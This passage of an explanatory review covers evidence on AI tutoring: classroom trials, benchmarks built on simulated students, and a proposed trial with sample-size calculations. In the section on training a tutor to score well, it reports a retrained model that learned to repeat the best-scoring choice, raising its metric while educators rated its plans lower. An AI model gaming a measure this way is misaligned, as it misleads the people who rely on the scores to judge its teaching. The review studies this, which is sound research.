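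The loss in grades was smaller and less certain (0.29 SD, not significant at the 5% level) across all the courses, including those where the researchers could match instructors only with colleagues teaching something similar. The abstract of the first version of the paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gave only the larger figure for grades.

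Brendan Bartanen, an education researcher, thinks many of the paper's main claims are unsupported or wrong. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those had a single session. Most of the use came from one or two science and technology courses. He also objects to calling it tutoring, because only two instructors ended the term with the tutoring mode switched on. He would have expected so little use to have no effect.

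A simple calculation supports him. If the assistant lowered grades only among students who used it, their average loss would have to be

0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD.

A loss that large would take an average student close to the bottom of the class, often after one or two conversations. Even if each user had lost a full SD, use of the assistant would explain only 0.15 of the 0.37.

Either the assistant affected students who never opened it or the classes differed for some other reason. An official AI tool might have made students feel freer to use ChatGPT, and the assistant's records would not include that use. Palmer (2026) notes in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that students had other AI tools. Instructors who expected the assistant to answer questions might also have run their courses differently.

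Chance could also explain the result. The researchers randomised 30 instructors rather than individual students, so the trial is smaller than the number of students makes it look. An instructor who marks strictly or sets few online quizzes can change a whole class's results, and with about 15 instructors in each group, these differences may not balance out. Handing in less work can also lower a course grade directly, even if the student has learned as much. The university's provost told Palmer that the study had produced no clear findings, and the university has not yet released the assistant more widely.

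By contrast, a larger trial found that AI improved learning. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 enrolments over three terms, in classes where instructors designed the AI activities. At Maryland, most instructors left the assistant on its default setting. The contrast suggests that building AI into the teaching matters more than adding it to the website, although the two trials also differed in other ways.

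### Do these trials concern difficulty at all?

Khanmigo kept the work difficult by withholding answers, but pupils had no conversation about most of their mistakes. The trial therefore can't show whether its hints were better for learning than full solutions would have been. At Maryland, 73.8% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. The first prediction is that information, explanations and solutions do harm when they replace work the test requires, but about 85% of the students never received any of this help.

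Both results are mainly about engagement, meaning whether students do the work at all. Engagement and difficulty overlap, because an online quiz is retrieval practice and writing a discussion post requires students to generate something. If Maryland students really did less of both, they lost useful difficulties even though the assistant had not done the work for them. The published participation figure combines quizzes with discussions and submissions, so it doesn't show how much retrieval practice they missed. Final grades also can't substitute for a delayed test of retention.

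The theories assume that the learner tries to recall the formula or solve the problem. Learners will usually try for an hour in a laboratory, and a good human tutor can keep them trying for a term. The Khanmigo trial shows that a tutor may achieve little if it leaves the hard work to pupils but doesn't get them to do it.

### When a person stays in the conversation

AI tutoring has done better when a person stayed involved. Google and Eedi, a British education company, tested a model called LearnLM with 165 pupils in five UK secondary schools. When a pupil's answer revealed a misconception, the platform opened a text chat with what it described as a human tutor. In some sessions, chosen at random, a human tutor wrote the messages. In the others LearnLM drafted them, and an expert tutor checked each one before sending it.

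The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts unchanged or with only one or two characters altered, and factual errors were rare. According to Oreopoulos and Low's summary, pupils in the LearnLM sessions did at least as well as those with human tutors alone. The LearnLM pupils solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% after human tutoring. In a trial of this size the difference could be due to chance, and solving problems on the next topic does not measure retention weeks later.

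This trial removed most of the differences between an AI tutor and a human one. The chat started without the pupil having to ask, an expert caught the mistakes, and pupils believed that a person was talking to them. The main remaining difference was the quality of the messages, and the model's were about as good as a human tutor's. Khanmigo's weak uptake therefore probably had less to do with what a model can write than with who started the conversation and whether pupils felt they had to answer. A trial in which pupils knew that LearnLM was writing the messages could test whether that sense of obligation matters.

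Tutor CoPilot kept the human tutor in charge. Tutors in an online chat could ask GPT-4 for advice, and it suggested three replies based on different teaching strategies. The tutor could use one, edit it or ignore them all. *LLM Support for Tutors* describes a two-month trial with 874 tutors and 1,787 pupils in grades 3 to 8. Pupils whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* reports that the tool especially helped pupils with less experienced or lower-rated tutors.

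The AI tool helped tutors ask more guiding questions and give away the answer less often, so human tutors don't always withhold answers on their own. The tutor a school can hire may be new to the job, yet comparisons between people and AI often set an excellent tutor against an average chatbot. Here too, the programme measured mastery during the tutoring, not weeks later.

Neither trial shows that a human must check every message. A researcher at Eedi told KION that AI could be the "front line" tutor, with people taking over when a student derails the conversation or the AI can't correct a misconception. AI tutors have also produced gains without such checks. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), pupils in England who revised science with an AI tutor called Medly scored 0.33 SD higher than pupils who revised as usual. But 31% of the pupils who took the first test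 missed the final one, with more missing from the comparison group, so the true gain could be smaller or larger.

### What if AI is always at hand?

Someone might object that remembering material without help matters less now that most people carry an AI with them, and that the Turkish pupils who did worse on the exam had lost something they will rarely need. Liu, Sweet and colleagues distinguish working efficiently with AI from developing the knowledge to work independently, and the objection is that independent knowledge has lost much of its value.

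This is right for some knowledge. A programmer who forgets a function's name loses a few seconds looking it up, and few people would want a course to spend hours preventing that. But there are at least three reasons to want people to remember a good deal of what they learn.

People need knowledge to check what an AI tells them. Suppose an AI gets one answer in 20 wrong. Someone who notices 80% of its errors will accept a wrong answer 1% of the time (0.05 × 0.2), and someone who notices 20% will accept one 4% of the time (0.05 × 0.8). In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who had learned with AI fell furthest behind on finding errors in code, the skill that checking requires.

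This reply weakens as models improve, because there are fewer errors to find. There are already very few in school algebra. But people also have to check whether they asked the right question. A student who tells the AI to rank footballers by their average score will get a correct average, even if the problem was about consistency.

People also use what they know to learn new things. A student learning calculus often has to solve a quadratic equation in the middle of a longer problem. If the method is familiar, it takes up little working memory. If not, the student has to ask the AI for it, read the reply and remember why they needed it. The AI could also do the calculus, so this argument applies only if the student will eventually need to understand something that builds on it, and few people know at 15 which subjects they will need.

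Finally, some work happens without AI. A nurse in an emergency or a teacher facing an unexpected question doesn't have time to consult a chatbot, and some workplaces don't allow staff to enter confidential material into one. Exams are a poor example, because schools ban AI from them by choice. People who usually work with AI may also give up sooner when they have to work without it.

These replies support keeping some skills more than others. A school could reasonably stop teaching long division by hand but still teach estimation, because a pupil who can't estimate won't notice a misplaced decimal point.

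## Can a model's teaching be tested without human learners?

A trial with pupils can take months, and developers may have replaced the AI tutor before the results come out. It is quicker to test the tutor on a simulated student, which is a language model playing a learner. Researchers can also test several tutors on the same simulated student, which is impossible with a person. Such tests can measure how an AI tutor behaves, including when it steps in and how much it reveals, but it is much more doubtful that they can measure learning.

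### A test of when to step in

*AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) introduces INT-BENCH, a benchmark that turns the assistance dilemma into a scored game. A small language model plays the student, which first tries a problem alone and writes out its reasoning. A larger model plays the teacher, which has the correct solution and sees the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, the teacher either waits or sends the student a message, but it can send only one message per problem.

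If the teacher steps in, the program cuts off the student's reasoning at that point and inserts the teacher's message. The student continues from there and gives a new answer. It then tries a related problem that needs the same skill, with access to a record of the first problem and the teacher's message.

INT-BENCH has four main measures:

- Intervention frequency is the share of problems on which the teacher steps in.
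- Timing is how far through the student's original reasoning this happens, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.
- Immediate helpfulness is the share of answers that change from wrong to right after a message, minus the share that change from right to wrong.
- Generalisation is the same calculation for the related problem, comparing the student's answers with and without the record of the first problem.

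In this invented example, the teacher sees five problems and steps in on four:

| Problem | Alone | Teacher steps in at | After the message | Related problem, without the record | Related problem, with the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | 0.10 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2 | Wrong | 0.20 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 3 | Right | 0.20 | Right | Right | Right |
| 4 | Right | 0.30 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
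| 5 | Right | Never | – | – | – |

The scores are:

frequency = 4 / 5 = 0.80

timing = (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.30) / 4 = 0.20

immediate helpfulness = (1 + 1 + 0 − 1) / 4 = 0.25

generalisation = (0 + 1 + 0 − 1) / 4 = 0

This teacher steps in early and often, and raises the number of correct answers but does not improve the student's results on related problems. The real results looked much the same.

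### Early help and no reliable gain on new problems

Teo and colleagues tested four teacher models on 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. The models stepped in on 90% of problems, on average 18% of the way through the student's reasoning. Their messages changed 25.5% of answers from wrong to right and 5.4% from right to wrong, a net gain of about 20 percentage points.

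The gain did not carry over to related problems. With a record of the teacher's help, the student's accuracy changed by −0.02 in mathematics, −0.04 in debugging and +0.04 in brain teasers. With a record of the student's own unaided attempt, the changes were almost the same (−0.01, −0.03 and +0.03), so the teacher's message made a difference of only about 0.01 in either direction.

This doesn't show that the student would have learned more from later or smaller hints. Teo and colleagues gave the student the related problems only after help from models that had read the reasoning piece by piece, so they had no comparison with a teacher that waited longer or hinted less.

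The models intervened less often when they were given the student's full reasoning and told whether its answer was right. With this information, they intervened on 54% of problems, but on fewer than 3% of those the student had solved alone, and the net gain rose to 0.30. A real tutor can't know in advance whether a student will succeed, so these figures show how selective the models can be under ideal conditions.

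Part of that difference may come from how often the program asked. A model reading piece by piece had to decide again after every 50 characters. If it had a 10% chance of stepping in each time, then over 20 pieces it would do so on

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

of problems, even if it was inclined to wait. But this can't explain the behaviour of GPT-5.2, which usually stepped in after the first piece or two. In a check on the debugging problems, it still did so when the pieces were six times as long, and when its instructions were to intervene only if truly necessary.

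The models included in the average also differed widely. Gemini 3 Flash stepped in on only 37% of the mathematics problems, and did so nearly halfway through. Not all language models interrupt early, then, and newer models may behave differently from these four.

### How people played the same game

Teo and colleagues also had 50 people play the teacher on 30 of the brain teasers, half of them reading piece by piece and half seeing everything first. This table compares the people who read piece by piece with the models that did the same:

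| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in | 94% | 74% |
| Average timing | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Stepped in when the student would have succeeded alone | 72% | 37% |
| Messages that revealed the full solution | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Messages that came close to revealing it | 45.1% | 29.7% |

One puzzle turns BEETROOT into YOURSELF a few letters at a time, and the answer is "be true to yourself". GPT-5.2 intervened after the student had written only that the sequence started with "BEETRO", and explained that BEETROOT sounds like "be true to". One person read several steps of the student's mistaken reasoning about moving letters before suggesting that the student say the phrase out loud.

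When people knew the student would succeed, they still stepped in 40% of the time, whereas the models never did. Some of their messages praised the student or pointed out a flawed step on the way to a correct answer. INT-BENCH gives no credit for either, because it scores only whether answers are right.

The comparison has some weaknesses. People pressed an arrow key to read on and a different key to step in, while the models had to answer yes or no after every piece, which may have made waiting easier for people. About half of the participants had no teaching experience, so their choices are not a standard for good tutoring. VanLehn's finding that physics students seldom learned from an explanation unless they were already stuck is a better reason to think tutors should wait.

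### Benchmarks that grade the tutor's replies

Most benchmarks judge what a tutor writes without checking what happens to a student afterwards. MathTutorBench tests whether a model can do mathematics, understand a student's work (such as by finding the mistake in it) and write a teacher's reply. It grades replies with a model trained to distinguish expert teachers' replies from novices'. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that teaching skill does not increase with problem-solving skill on this benchmark.

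Training can raise the teaching score a lot. The tutor in *Sherpa* (2026) averaged 79.2% on the four tasks that involve writing replies. The same model averaged 52.5% before training, and PedagogicalRL, another trained tutor, averaged 63.2%. The *Sherpa* tutor's score for scaffolding, meaning support that still leaves work for the student, rose from 33.1% to 72.0% on the standard version of the task.

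Scale AI's *TutorBench* covers six subjects, including physics, biology and computer science. In each of its 1,490 examples, a model has to answer a confused student's follow-up question, give feedback on work or offer a hint. Another language model marks the response against a checklist specific to that example. The checklists contain 15,220 criteria in all, according to Scale AI. The marking model agreed with human experts at a rate of 0.78, about as often as the experts agreed with each other (0.75).

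None of the first 16 models tested on TutorBench scored above 56%. Muse Spark is first on Scale Labs' leaderboard with 68.55%, ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro. Models did worst, averaging 37.4%, when they had to offer alternative solutions, examples or analogies, which a tutor needs when a student hasn't understood the first explanation.

TutorMoments, from the research institute Ai2, comes closest to testing the assistance dilemma. It uses moments from real tutoring sessions with pupils in grades 2 to 7. In some of these moments the pupil needs more support, and in others a harder question. Seven models tutored a simulated student. They adapted much better when their instructions spelled out the trade-off between too much and too little support, but they then relied on a few kinds of response.

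Automated judges can disagree about the quality of a model's teaching. In *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors* (2026), two automated judges ranked tutors similarly (a correlation of 0.80), but their scores correlated at only 0.48. Even if a judge agreed perfectly with experts, its scores would show only how good the teaching looked to them.

### Training a tutor to score well

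A score becomes less reliable when developers train a tutor to raise it. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) tested this with a measure of how well a tutor adapts to a learner. A model read a short description of a learner and planned five activities, making five choices for each, such as how much support to give. The measure scored every choice against the description and averaged the results on a scale from −1 to 1.

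The researchers then retrained a model on the cases where the original tutor had scored worst. Its average score rose from +0.05 to +0.42. But 31 trained educators, who did not know which plans came from the retrained model, rated the new plans lower than the original ones, with an average of 3.03 compared with 4.46.

The retrained model had learned to repeat the best-scoring choice in all five activities. Suppose that, for a beginner, full guidance scores 0.6, partial guidance 0.3 and independent work 0. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem. A sensible plan that gradually withdraws support scores

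(0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0) / 5 = 0.36,

while full guidance every time scores 0.6. The measure treats the learner as a beginner throughout, so it penalises the tutor for expecting the first activities to teach anything. A benchmark that grades each reply separately could have the same flaw.

### What a simulated student cannot show

The student model in INT-BENCH does not learn in the sense that matters for retention, because the lesson does not change its weights, the numbers that store what a model acquired in training. When it tries the related problem, its context (the text a model reads before answering) contains the first problem, the teacher's message and the corrected reasoning, much as if a human student took an exam with marked homework on the desk. If the researchers removed that text, the lesson would have no effect on the student's answers.

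Difficulties that work through human memory therefore have no effect on the simulated student. In Bjork and Bjork's theory, recalling a method on Thursday helps because the student has partly forgotten it since Monday. The simulated student has forgotten nothing, and a three-day gap does not change the text it reads. INT-BENCH could show no benefit from waiting or spacing even if both greatly helped people.

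Productive failure is a less clear case. A failed attempt might help a model use the explanation that follows, because both are in its context. But that would show how a model uses text, so researchers would still have to check whether people respond the same way.

A simulated student also doesn't give up. In INT-BENCH, it is instructed to use the teacher's message and always continues, but in Tennessee, the typical pupil ignored Khanmigo after most mistakes. A simulated student will wait for a slow reply or answer a tenth guiding question without getting bored, so a tutor that real pupils would abandon can still score well.

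Even within a single lesson, simulated students often behave unlike real ones. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a "competence paradox", in which a capable model told to act like a beginner keeps using knowledge a beginner wouldn't have. Teachers have found simulated students too attentive, too articulate and emotionally flat. A real student's misconception tends to survive a correction or two, so *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) proposes testing whether a simulated student's misconception persists during a conversation. If it disappears at the first hint, almost any tutor will look effective. Yet *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) reports that hardly any research has thoroughly checked how closely simulated students resemble human ones.

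Researchers can change a model's weights to make it a more convincing beginner. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by removing knowledge from a model and then teaching it again. This may stop the simulated student from drifting back towards expertise, but it doesn't make the student forget as people do.

A designer could program forgetting into the simulated student, for example by making it lose more of what it reads than of what it works out. Working things out would then look better for retention, but only because the designer had assumed so. To choose realistic forgetting rates, the designer would need the experiments on people that the simulation was meant to replace.

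Developers can still use simulated students to find out whether a tutor gives away answers or ignores its instructions, and fix such faults before any pupil uses it. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025) also finds them useful for adjusting the difficulty of test questions and for giving new teachers practice.

### Do benchmark scores predict learning?

Researchers still need to check whether people taught by tutors with higher benchmark scores do better on a delayed test. Adak and colleagues examined 88 studies of AI tutors and found that 76 at least assessed the quality of the teaching. Only ten measured human learning, and only one of those tested transfer or delayed retention. Many of the others were not designed to measure learning, but this leaves very little evidence to check a benchmark against.

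Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, ran a related test on 14,637 replies from GPT-4o-mini to students on a university AI course. They graded each reply by how much of the task it did for the student. About 55% gave a complete solution, 40% explained an approach, and 0.3% gave a hint. The students later took three exams without AI. After the researchers controlled for earlier marks and the kinds of message each student sent, the average level of help explained only 1 to 2 percentage points more of the variation in exam scores, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

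That is weak evidence that the level of help doesn't matter, because nearly everyone got a lot of help. If almost no students receive hints, the exam results can't show what effect hints would have had. The study also used only one model, so it couldn't test whether tutors with better scores teach more.

*A Unified Response Framework for Questions and Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) aims to base a benchmark on student outcomes. It found that students were more likely to answer the next question correctly when the tutor had set tasks that were easy for their level. GPT-5.4 set harder tasks than all but one of the human tutors, which the paper counts as an advantage for the humans. However, stronger students find any given task easier and are also more likely to get the next question right, which could produce the same pattern. The next answer in a lesson also measures performance rather than retention,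 so a benchmark that rewarded it could favour easy practice even where students would remember more after harder practice.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a trial by the company Handshake AI, is the closest attempt at the missing check. It tested 2,383 adults on questions like those in the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. Between two unaided tests, participants spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos. In a separate study, experts compared the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems. A program also checked the tutoring conversations for six signs of good teaching, such as asking for explanations.

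The AI tutors differed clearly in their expert ratings and conversation scores, but not in their students' learning gains. Among the 12 tutors that taught both the mathematical and verbal sections, average gains ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 percentage points, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.755). Claude Opus 5 had the highest conversation score of the 12 but only the tenth-largest gain. Human tutors scored lower than every AI tutor on the conversation measure, yet their students gained 14.9 points.

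The published figures also allow a rough calculation of how well the conversation scores predicted learning. If one ranks the 12 AI tutors on both measures, the squared differences between their ranks add up to 288, which gives a rank correlation of

1 − (6 × 288) / (12 × (12² − 1)) ≈ −0.01.

A value of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly, and 0 means that one says nothing about the other.

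The measure may still have value. Each tutor's average gain was uncertain by more than two points in either direction, so the ranking by gain is partly due to chance. If the tutors were about equally effective, no benchmark could have predicted which would teach most. The program's rules may also suit typed chats better than the human tutors' spoken lessons, and Northcutt and colleagues say they had not validated the rules as predictors of learning.

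The trial also tested people immediately after the lesson, so it can't show whether the tutors differed in how much their students retained. Equal gains after an hour wouldn't rule out a difference later, because an early result can reverse within days, as it did for rereading.

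## What trial would test the predictions on people?

A simulated student can't forget a lesson over a month or misjudge how much of it will last, so the five predictions about AI help need a trial with people. Published trials have each tested part of these predictions. One larger trial could test nearly all of them by giving learners the same AI model under different instructions, then testing the learners without help immediately, after a week or after a month.

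### One model, several instructions

The lesson could cover word problems that lead to quadratic equations, such as working out when a thrown ball lands. The learners would be 15- and 16-year-olds, including some who have never met quadratics and some who can already solve simple ones. Researchers would pretest them on the topic and use a cut-off chosen beforehand to divide them into equal numbers of beginners and more advanced learners. They would then randomly assign the learners within each half to the trial's groups, so that every group has the same mix of prior knowledge.

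Everyone practises for one hour in a supervised computer room:

| Group | The hour of practice |
|---|---|
| No AI | Learners read a textbook page on the method and solve problems. After a mistake they see a worked solution. |
| Answers on request | Learners have the same page, problems and solutions, plus a chatbot that gives the full answer to anyone who asks. |
| Guided help | Learners have the same page, problems and solutions, plus a chatbot that gives hints and asks questions but never gives the answer. |
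| Attempt-first | Learners spend 15 minutes alone on a hard problem. The chatbot then explains the solution, starting from what they tried, and they practise alone. |
| Worked example | The chatbot explains the solution to the hard problem, including common mistakes. Learners then spend 15 minutes alone on a similar one and practise alone. |

All four chatbots use the same version of the same model and differ only in their instructions, the text the model receives before a learner's first message. The attempt-first and worked-example groups get the same explanation and the same amount of practice, but in a different order. For advanced learners, trying the hard problem first is closer to retrieval practice than to productive failure, so the comparison among beginners is the fair test of productive failure.

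Models don't always follow instructions, so researchers should check the conversations. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports such a check from a trial in Sierra Leone, where pupils used the Gemini chatbot's Guided Learning mode. A guiding question appeared in 76.4% of the model's messages, and a direct solution in 2.1%. A guided chatbot that gave solutions in 40% of its messages would belong in the answers-on-request group.

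The researchers would then repeat the trial with other companies' models, keeping the instructions, problems and tests the same. Each repeat needs its own no-AI group, because next year's pupils may differ from this year's. If giving answers on request lowers later scores by a similar amount with every model, the instruction to give them is the likely cause. If guided help works with one model but not with another, the result depends on the model, and schools should be wary of general claims about guided help.

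### What to measure

The trial needs six outcomes:

- Aided completion is the share of practice problems that learners get right during the hour, with whatever help they have.
- Retention is their unaided score on new problems of the same kind, a week or a month later.
- Transfer is their unaided score on different problems that need the same method, such as finding the width of a path around a garden.
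- Time covers minutes spent solving problems, reading explanations and doing neither.
- Giving up covers skipped problems and answers too quick to be serious. In their reading experiment, Liu and colleagues counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.
- Predicted score is what learners think, at the end of the hour, they would get on an unaided test after the delay assigned to them.

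The tests should also include conceptual questions, such as why a quadratic equation can have two solutions when the ball lands only once. Learners should write out their answers, because lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions look like knowledge that never fades. Whoever writes the chatbot's instructions should not write the tests. Google and Fab AI hired an assessment company, Oxford MeasurEd, which calculated pupils' scores without knowing who had used Gemini.

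### Which results would support or refute each prediction?

| Prediction | Supporting result | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI help does harm when the AI does the work the test requires | Learners do worse on the step their chatbot did for them | They do equally well on both steps, or one group does worse on both |
| The harm to retention grows with delay | After a month, the answers-on-request group keeps a smaller share of its early score than the no-AI group | It keeps at least as large a share |
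| Trying first helps if good teaching follows | Attempt-first beginners beat worked-example beginners on concepts and transfer after a delay | Worked-example beginners do at least as well |
| Full explanations help beginners but not advanced learners | The worked-example group beats the no-AI group among beginners only | Both kinds of learner gain equally, or beginners don't gain |
| AI users overestimate their learning more than others do | The answers-on-request group's predictions are too high by more than the no-AI group's | They are too high by no more than that |

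Testing the first prediction requires two extra groups, because a chatbot that gives whole solutions does every step. The chatbot only sets up the equation for one group and only does the algebra for the other. The test scores the two steps separately.

A result counts against a prediction only if its confidence interval excludes any difference large enough to matter.

### How many people?

Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of 0.2 SD between two groups. They accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists, and they want an 80% chance of finding a real one (80% power). These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the bell curve, so each group needs

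2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392 people.

If 13% of people miss the later test, the researchers have to recruit 392 / 0.87 ≈ 451.

Some small trials of AI help have found differences of around 0.7 SD, which a new trial could detect with only 32 people per group. Planning for such a large effect would be unwise, because when researchers repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences, the effects are typically less than half their original size (*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, 2026).

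The prediction about delay needs more people because it compares two gaps. One is the gap between the answers-on-request and no-AI groups straight after practice, and the other is the gap after a month. If different people sit each test, the calculation involves four averages instead of two, each with its own chance error. To show that a gap of 0.2 SD has opened between the two tests, each of the four sets of people needs

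4 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 784 people,

or 902 where 13% drop out. A trial that is too small for this can leave a large change unexplained. Contractor and Reyes saw the advantage of AI access nearly halve in a week, but with 211 students they couldn't distinguish that fall from chance (p = 0.321).

Assuming dropout affects only the later tests, the trial would have to recruit:

| Group | Tested at once | Tested after a week | Tested after a month | Total |
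|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 784 | 451 | 902 | 2,137 |
| Answers on request | 784 | 451 | 902 | 2,137 |
| Guided help | 392 | 451 | 451 | 1,294 |
| Attempt-first | 392 | 451 | 451 | 1,294 |
| Worked example | 392 | 451 | 451 | 1,294 |
| **All groups** | **2,744** | **2,255** | **3,157** | **8,156** |

The researchers should also compare what percentage of its early score each group keeps. Suppose both groups average 60 out of 100 at first, with a standard deviation of 20, and the no-AI group keeps 75% of its score after a month. With 784 people in each set, the trial could detect a difference of about six percentage points, such as 75% against 69%.

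The researchers can test the predictions about beginners with the same recruits. If they combine the one-week and one-month results, 392 beginners remain in each of the attempt-first and worked-example groups, just enough to detect a difference of 0.2 SD. For the prediction about full explanations, they could detect a difference of about 0.26 SD between beginners' and advanced learners' gains. In the meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues, the corresponding difference was 0.93 SD.

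The two extra groups can be small because the researchers subtract each person's algebra score from their score for setting up equations, which removes much of the variation in general ability. If each chatbot lowers scores by 0.2 SD on the step it takes over, the groups differ by 0.4 SD on this measure. If the two scores correlate at 0.5, 98 people per group are enough.

Other choices would change these sample sizes considerably. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter threshold for new claims, p < 0.005, which would raise 392 to about 666. Ruling out a loss of more than 0.1 SD from guided help would take 1,568 people per group. If the test were so short that half the variation in its scores was noise, the sample sizes would double, which is a good reason to ask more than the four questions used in the Tennessee trial. Adjusting for a pretest that correlates at 0.6 with the final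 test would instead reduce 392 to about 251.

All these figures assume that the researchers assign individuals to groups, not whole classes. Google and Fab AI assigned 48 whole classes, so their trial's 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.027 to 0.488 SD, even with 1,763 pupils. If they had individually assigned the 1,423 pupils who took both tests, the interval would have extended roughly 0.10 SD on either side of the estimate, instead of 0.23. A trial of 8,156 individuals is large but possible, since Oreopoulos and colleagues used software to assign more than 6,000 pupils individually as they logged in. If fewer people are available, dropping some groups would be better than making every group too small. A trial with only the no-AI and answers-on-request groups, tested immediately and after a month, would need 3,372 recruits.

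### Why not test the same people twice?

If the same people took both tests and their two scores correlated at 0.5, comparing the gaps would take 784 people in all, rather than the 3,136 needed when different people sit each test. But the first test is retrieval practice, so it changes what the second one measures.

Suppose people who practised alone know 60% of the material at the end of the hour, and people who got answers know 45%. Suppose also that, with no test in between, both groups keep 60% of what they knew after a month. They would then score 36% and 27%, a gap of nine percentage points. If an early test raised the share both groups keep to 80%, they would score 48% and 36%. The early test would have hidden much of the forgetting and widened the gap by a third, to 12 points.

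An early test could distort the results even more, because retrieval practice without feedback helps very little when learners recall half the material or less. If the test helped only the group that practised alone, the later scores would be 48% and 27%. The gap would have grown from 15 points to 21, which would seem to confirm that AI users forget faster, even though the early test had caused the increase.

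In the trial by Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, scores hardly fell over 48 hours, possibly because participants had already answered the same questions in an early test. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a protocol for testing whether practice with AI improves people's unaided judgement of claims, uses new claims at each stage. It also treats a delayed test alone and a delayed test that follows an earlier one as separate conditions.

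Using separate questions at each delay helps because recalling a fact strengthens memory of that fact more than memory of others. The researchers could write three sets of questions and rotate them so that each set appears equally often at each delay. Contractor and Reyes did this with two essay questions per topic, randomly choosing which one each student answered first. New questions are only a partial solution for a skill, because solving any quadratic equation practises the method, even if the next one has different numbers.

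The main comparison should therefore include only people taking their first test. Some of those tested straight after practice could also return a month later to answer new questions. Comparing them with people taking their first test at one month would show how much the early test helped.

### What could spoil the comparison?

Unequal study time is the easiest problem to prevent. On the hardest exercise in the trial by Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, students using web search worked for 11.4 minutes and those using ChatGPT for 5.9. In the proposed trial, anyone who finishes early gets more problems until the hour ends. This will show whether AI makes an hour of practice more useful, but not what pupils do at home, where they can stop when they finish their homework.

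Learners may also use AI when they aren't supposed to. Rismanchian and colleagues found that students became faster at problems chatbots could solve, but only when nobody was watching. Both the practice and the tests need supervision. Nobody can supervise the month in between, so the trial should use a topic that the school won't teach during that time. Contractor and Reyes didn't tell students that their second session would include more tests, and only 5% looked up anything about their topic before it. Researchers can ask learners what they would score in a month without revealing that a test is coming.

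Dropout and exclusions distort a trial's results most when they affect one group more than another, as in the first experiment by Liu and colleagues. Suppose an extra 5% of one group goes missing, and those people would have scored 1 SD below average. Their absence raises the group's average by about 0.05 SD, a quarter of the effect the trial is designed to detect. Contractor and Reyes paid students $5 for attending one session and $50 for attending both, and 97% came back. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* recommends deciding in advance how to check whether missing scores could have changed the result.

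A weak comparison group makes an AI tool look more effective. In the cover letter experiments, people who practised alone learned almost nothing, so people using the AI tool had to learn only a little to do better. The no-AI group in this trial therefore sees worked solutions after mistakes, as the comparison group did in Oreopoulos and colleagues' trial.

Suddenly removing the AI, as in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, may also lower the immediate scores. It would be better to tell every group at the start that they will finish the session without help, and to give everyone a short break before the immediate test. The warning could make people in the answers-on-request group study more carefully than they would at home, but without it the immediate scores would be hard to interpret.

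Finally, the developer may replace the model during the trial. Pupils in Sierra Leone used Gemini 2.5 Pro for six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three. Google and Fab AI allowed this deliberately because ordinary classes would get the update too. That is reasonable for testing a service, but a trial comparing instructions needs a fixed version, as *Principles and Guidelines* recommends. That version will probably be out of date by the time the results appear, which is another reason to repeat the trial with newer models.

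### What are AI developers measuring?

Google has the most advanced programme of trials. In Sierra Leone, classes that used Gemini in about half their mathematics lessons scored 0.258 SD higher than classes with ordinary teaching. Google and Fab AI say this equals 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, which implies that pupils in comparable countries normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD a year. Stronger pupils gained more than weaker ones.

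The lessons ended on 5 December 2025, and the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of trials, lists 10 December as the end of data collection. The result therefore provides little evidence about retention. The trial also compared ordinary lessons with a package of teacher-planned lessons, work in pairs and guided help, so it can't show whether students learn more from guided help than from being given answers. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, says Google is running more trials around the world and has published a guide to its methods. Google also plans to study metacognition, people's awareness of their own thinking, which could help test the prediction about overconfidence.

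On its own website, Anthropic published the trial in which programmers learned less about a new library when they had an AI assistant. The company also plans to study the effects of its Claude for Teachers product in Detroit's public schools, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes an initial randomised trial of ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students through problems. More than 300 college students prepared for exams in microeconomics and neuroscience. Those with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than students using ordinary web resources. Scores did not clearly differ in neuroscience, where technical problems had reduced some students' study time.

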